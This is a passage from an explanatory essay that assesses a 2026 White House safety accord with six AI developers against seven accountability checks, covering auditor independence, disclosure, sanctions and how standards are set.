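The record of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, also gives reason for caution. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police its members properly. Nasdaq dealers, who had a lot of influence in the association, had been co-ordinating the prices they quoted at investors' expense, and the association neglected signs of it. Federal oversight eventually exposed the failure, which supports having a government agency oversee any AI body.

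Other critics worry that the body would be too strong. Olson reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argue that leading companies could use safety rules to keep their lead over newcomers. Expensive tests would indeed be a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google. The rules could limit this risk by applying only to the most capable models, whose developers can afford the tests, and by giving people from outside the industry most of the board seats.

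Companies have suggested other arrangements. Musk has proposed that rivals test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skills and incentive to look hard for faults, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate them, or to go easy on each other if each has something to hide. Amodei prefers evaluators who work inside the company with "employee-like access". OpenAI supports a bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, that would make outside evaluators compulsory, according to Rubio-Licht. Whether evaluators work inside the company or are required by law, it would still matter who chooses them, who pays them and whether they can speak publicly.

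### The accord against the seven checks

1. Do people see the information and understand it? Anyone can read the accord, which takes up one page without the signatures. The audits are another matter. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the companies have promised to announce only a roadmap for their controls. They hope the arrangement will give customers and the public confidence, but they have not promised to publish anything an auditor concludes. Some may do so anyway.

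2. When someone acts on it, does the choice take effect? Customers can't act on a report they never see, so the decision falls to the board committee, which is supposed to ensure that the company fixes any problems. The accord does not oblige it to delay a release in the meantime. Nobody will know how much power the committees have until one of them receives a bad report about a profitable model.

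3. Who sets the pass mark? Each company does, when it adopts its minimum internal standards in January. The December statement refers to "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, and the government and the companies have yet to define these fully, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could either raise the weakest ones or pull everyone down to them. It is too early to tell which.

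4. What does the company leave out? It can leave out almost anything. A company could announce that its auditor found the controls working and omit twenty pages of exceptions, and the accord would not oblige it to publish them. Outsiders could reduce this risk by asking every company the same questions about its audit and publicising refusals. It isn't clear whether the public will see the incident reports that the task force has asked for.

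5. Who joins, and what sanctions await members who fall short? The six signatories include most of the leading American developers, but not Microsoft or Amazon, and no Chinese company signed. There are no announced sanctions. With so few members and fixed dates, a company without an auditor on 1 January would be conspicuous, and the White House might embarrass it. Whether it would do so to a political ally is unknown.

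6. Who outside the scheme can penalise a false statement or a broken promise? The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but consumer protection law still applies. A company that advertised an "independent" audit by a firm it secretly controlled could face a deception case. If it wrote the audit into its published safety framework, California's law would also require it to follow through. The promise of a board meeting is much safer for the companies, because The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as writing only that they "will aim to" hold one. A company whose audit drags on for years would miss no deadline, since there isn't one.

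7. Who audits the claims, and who appoints and pays the auditor? The company hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, and the accord provides for no random assignment, central fund or re-checks. Oversight by independent directors may help, particularly if they choose the auditor and management doesn't. The companies have yet to disclose the terms on which their auditors will work. When they name them, the most useful details will be the fee, the access, who can end the contract, and whether the auditor may publish a conclusion the company dislikes.
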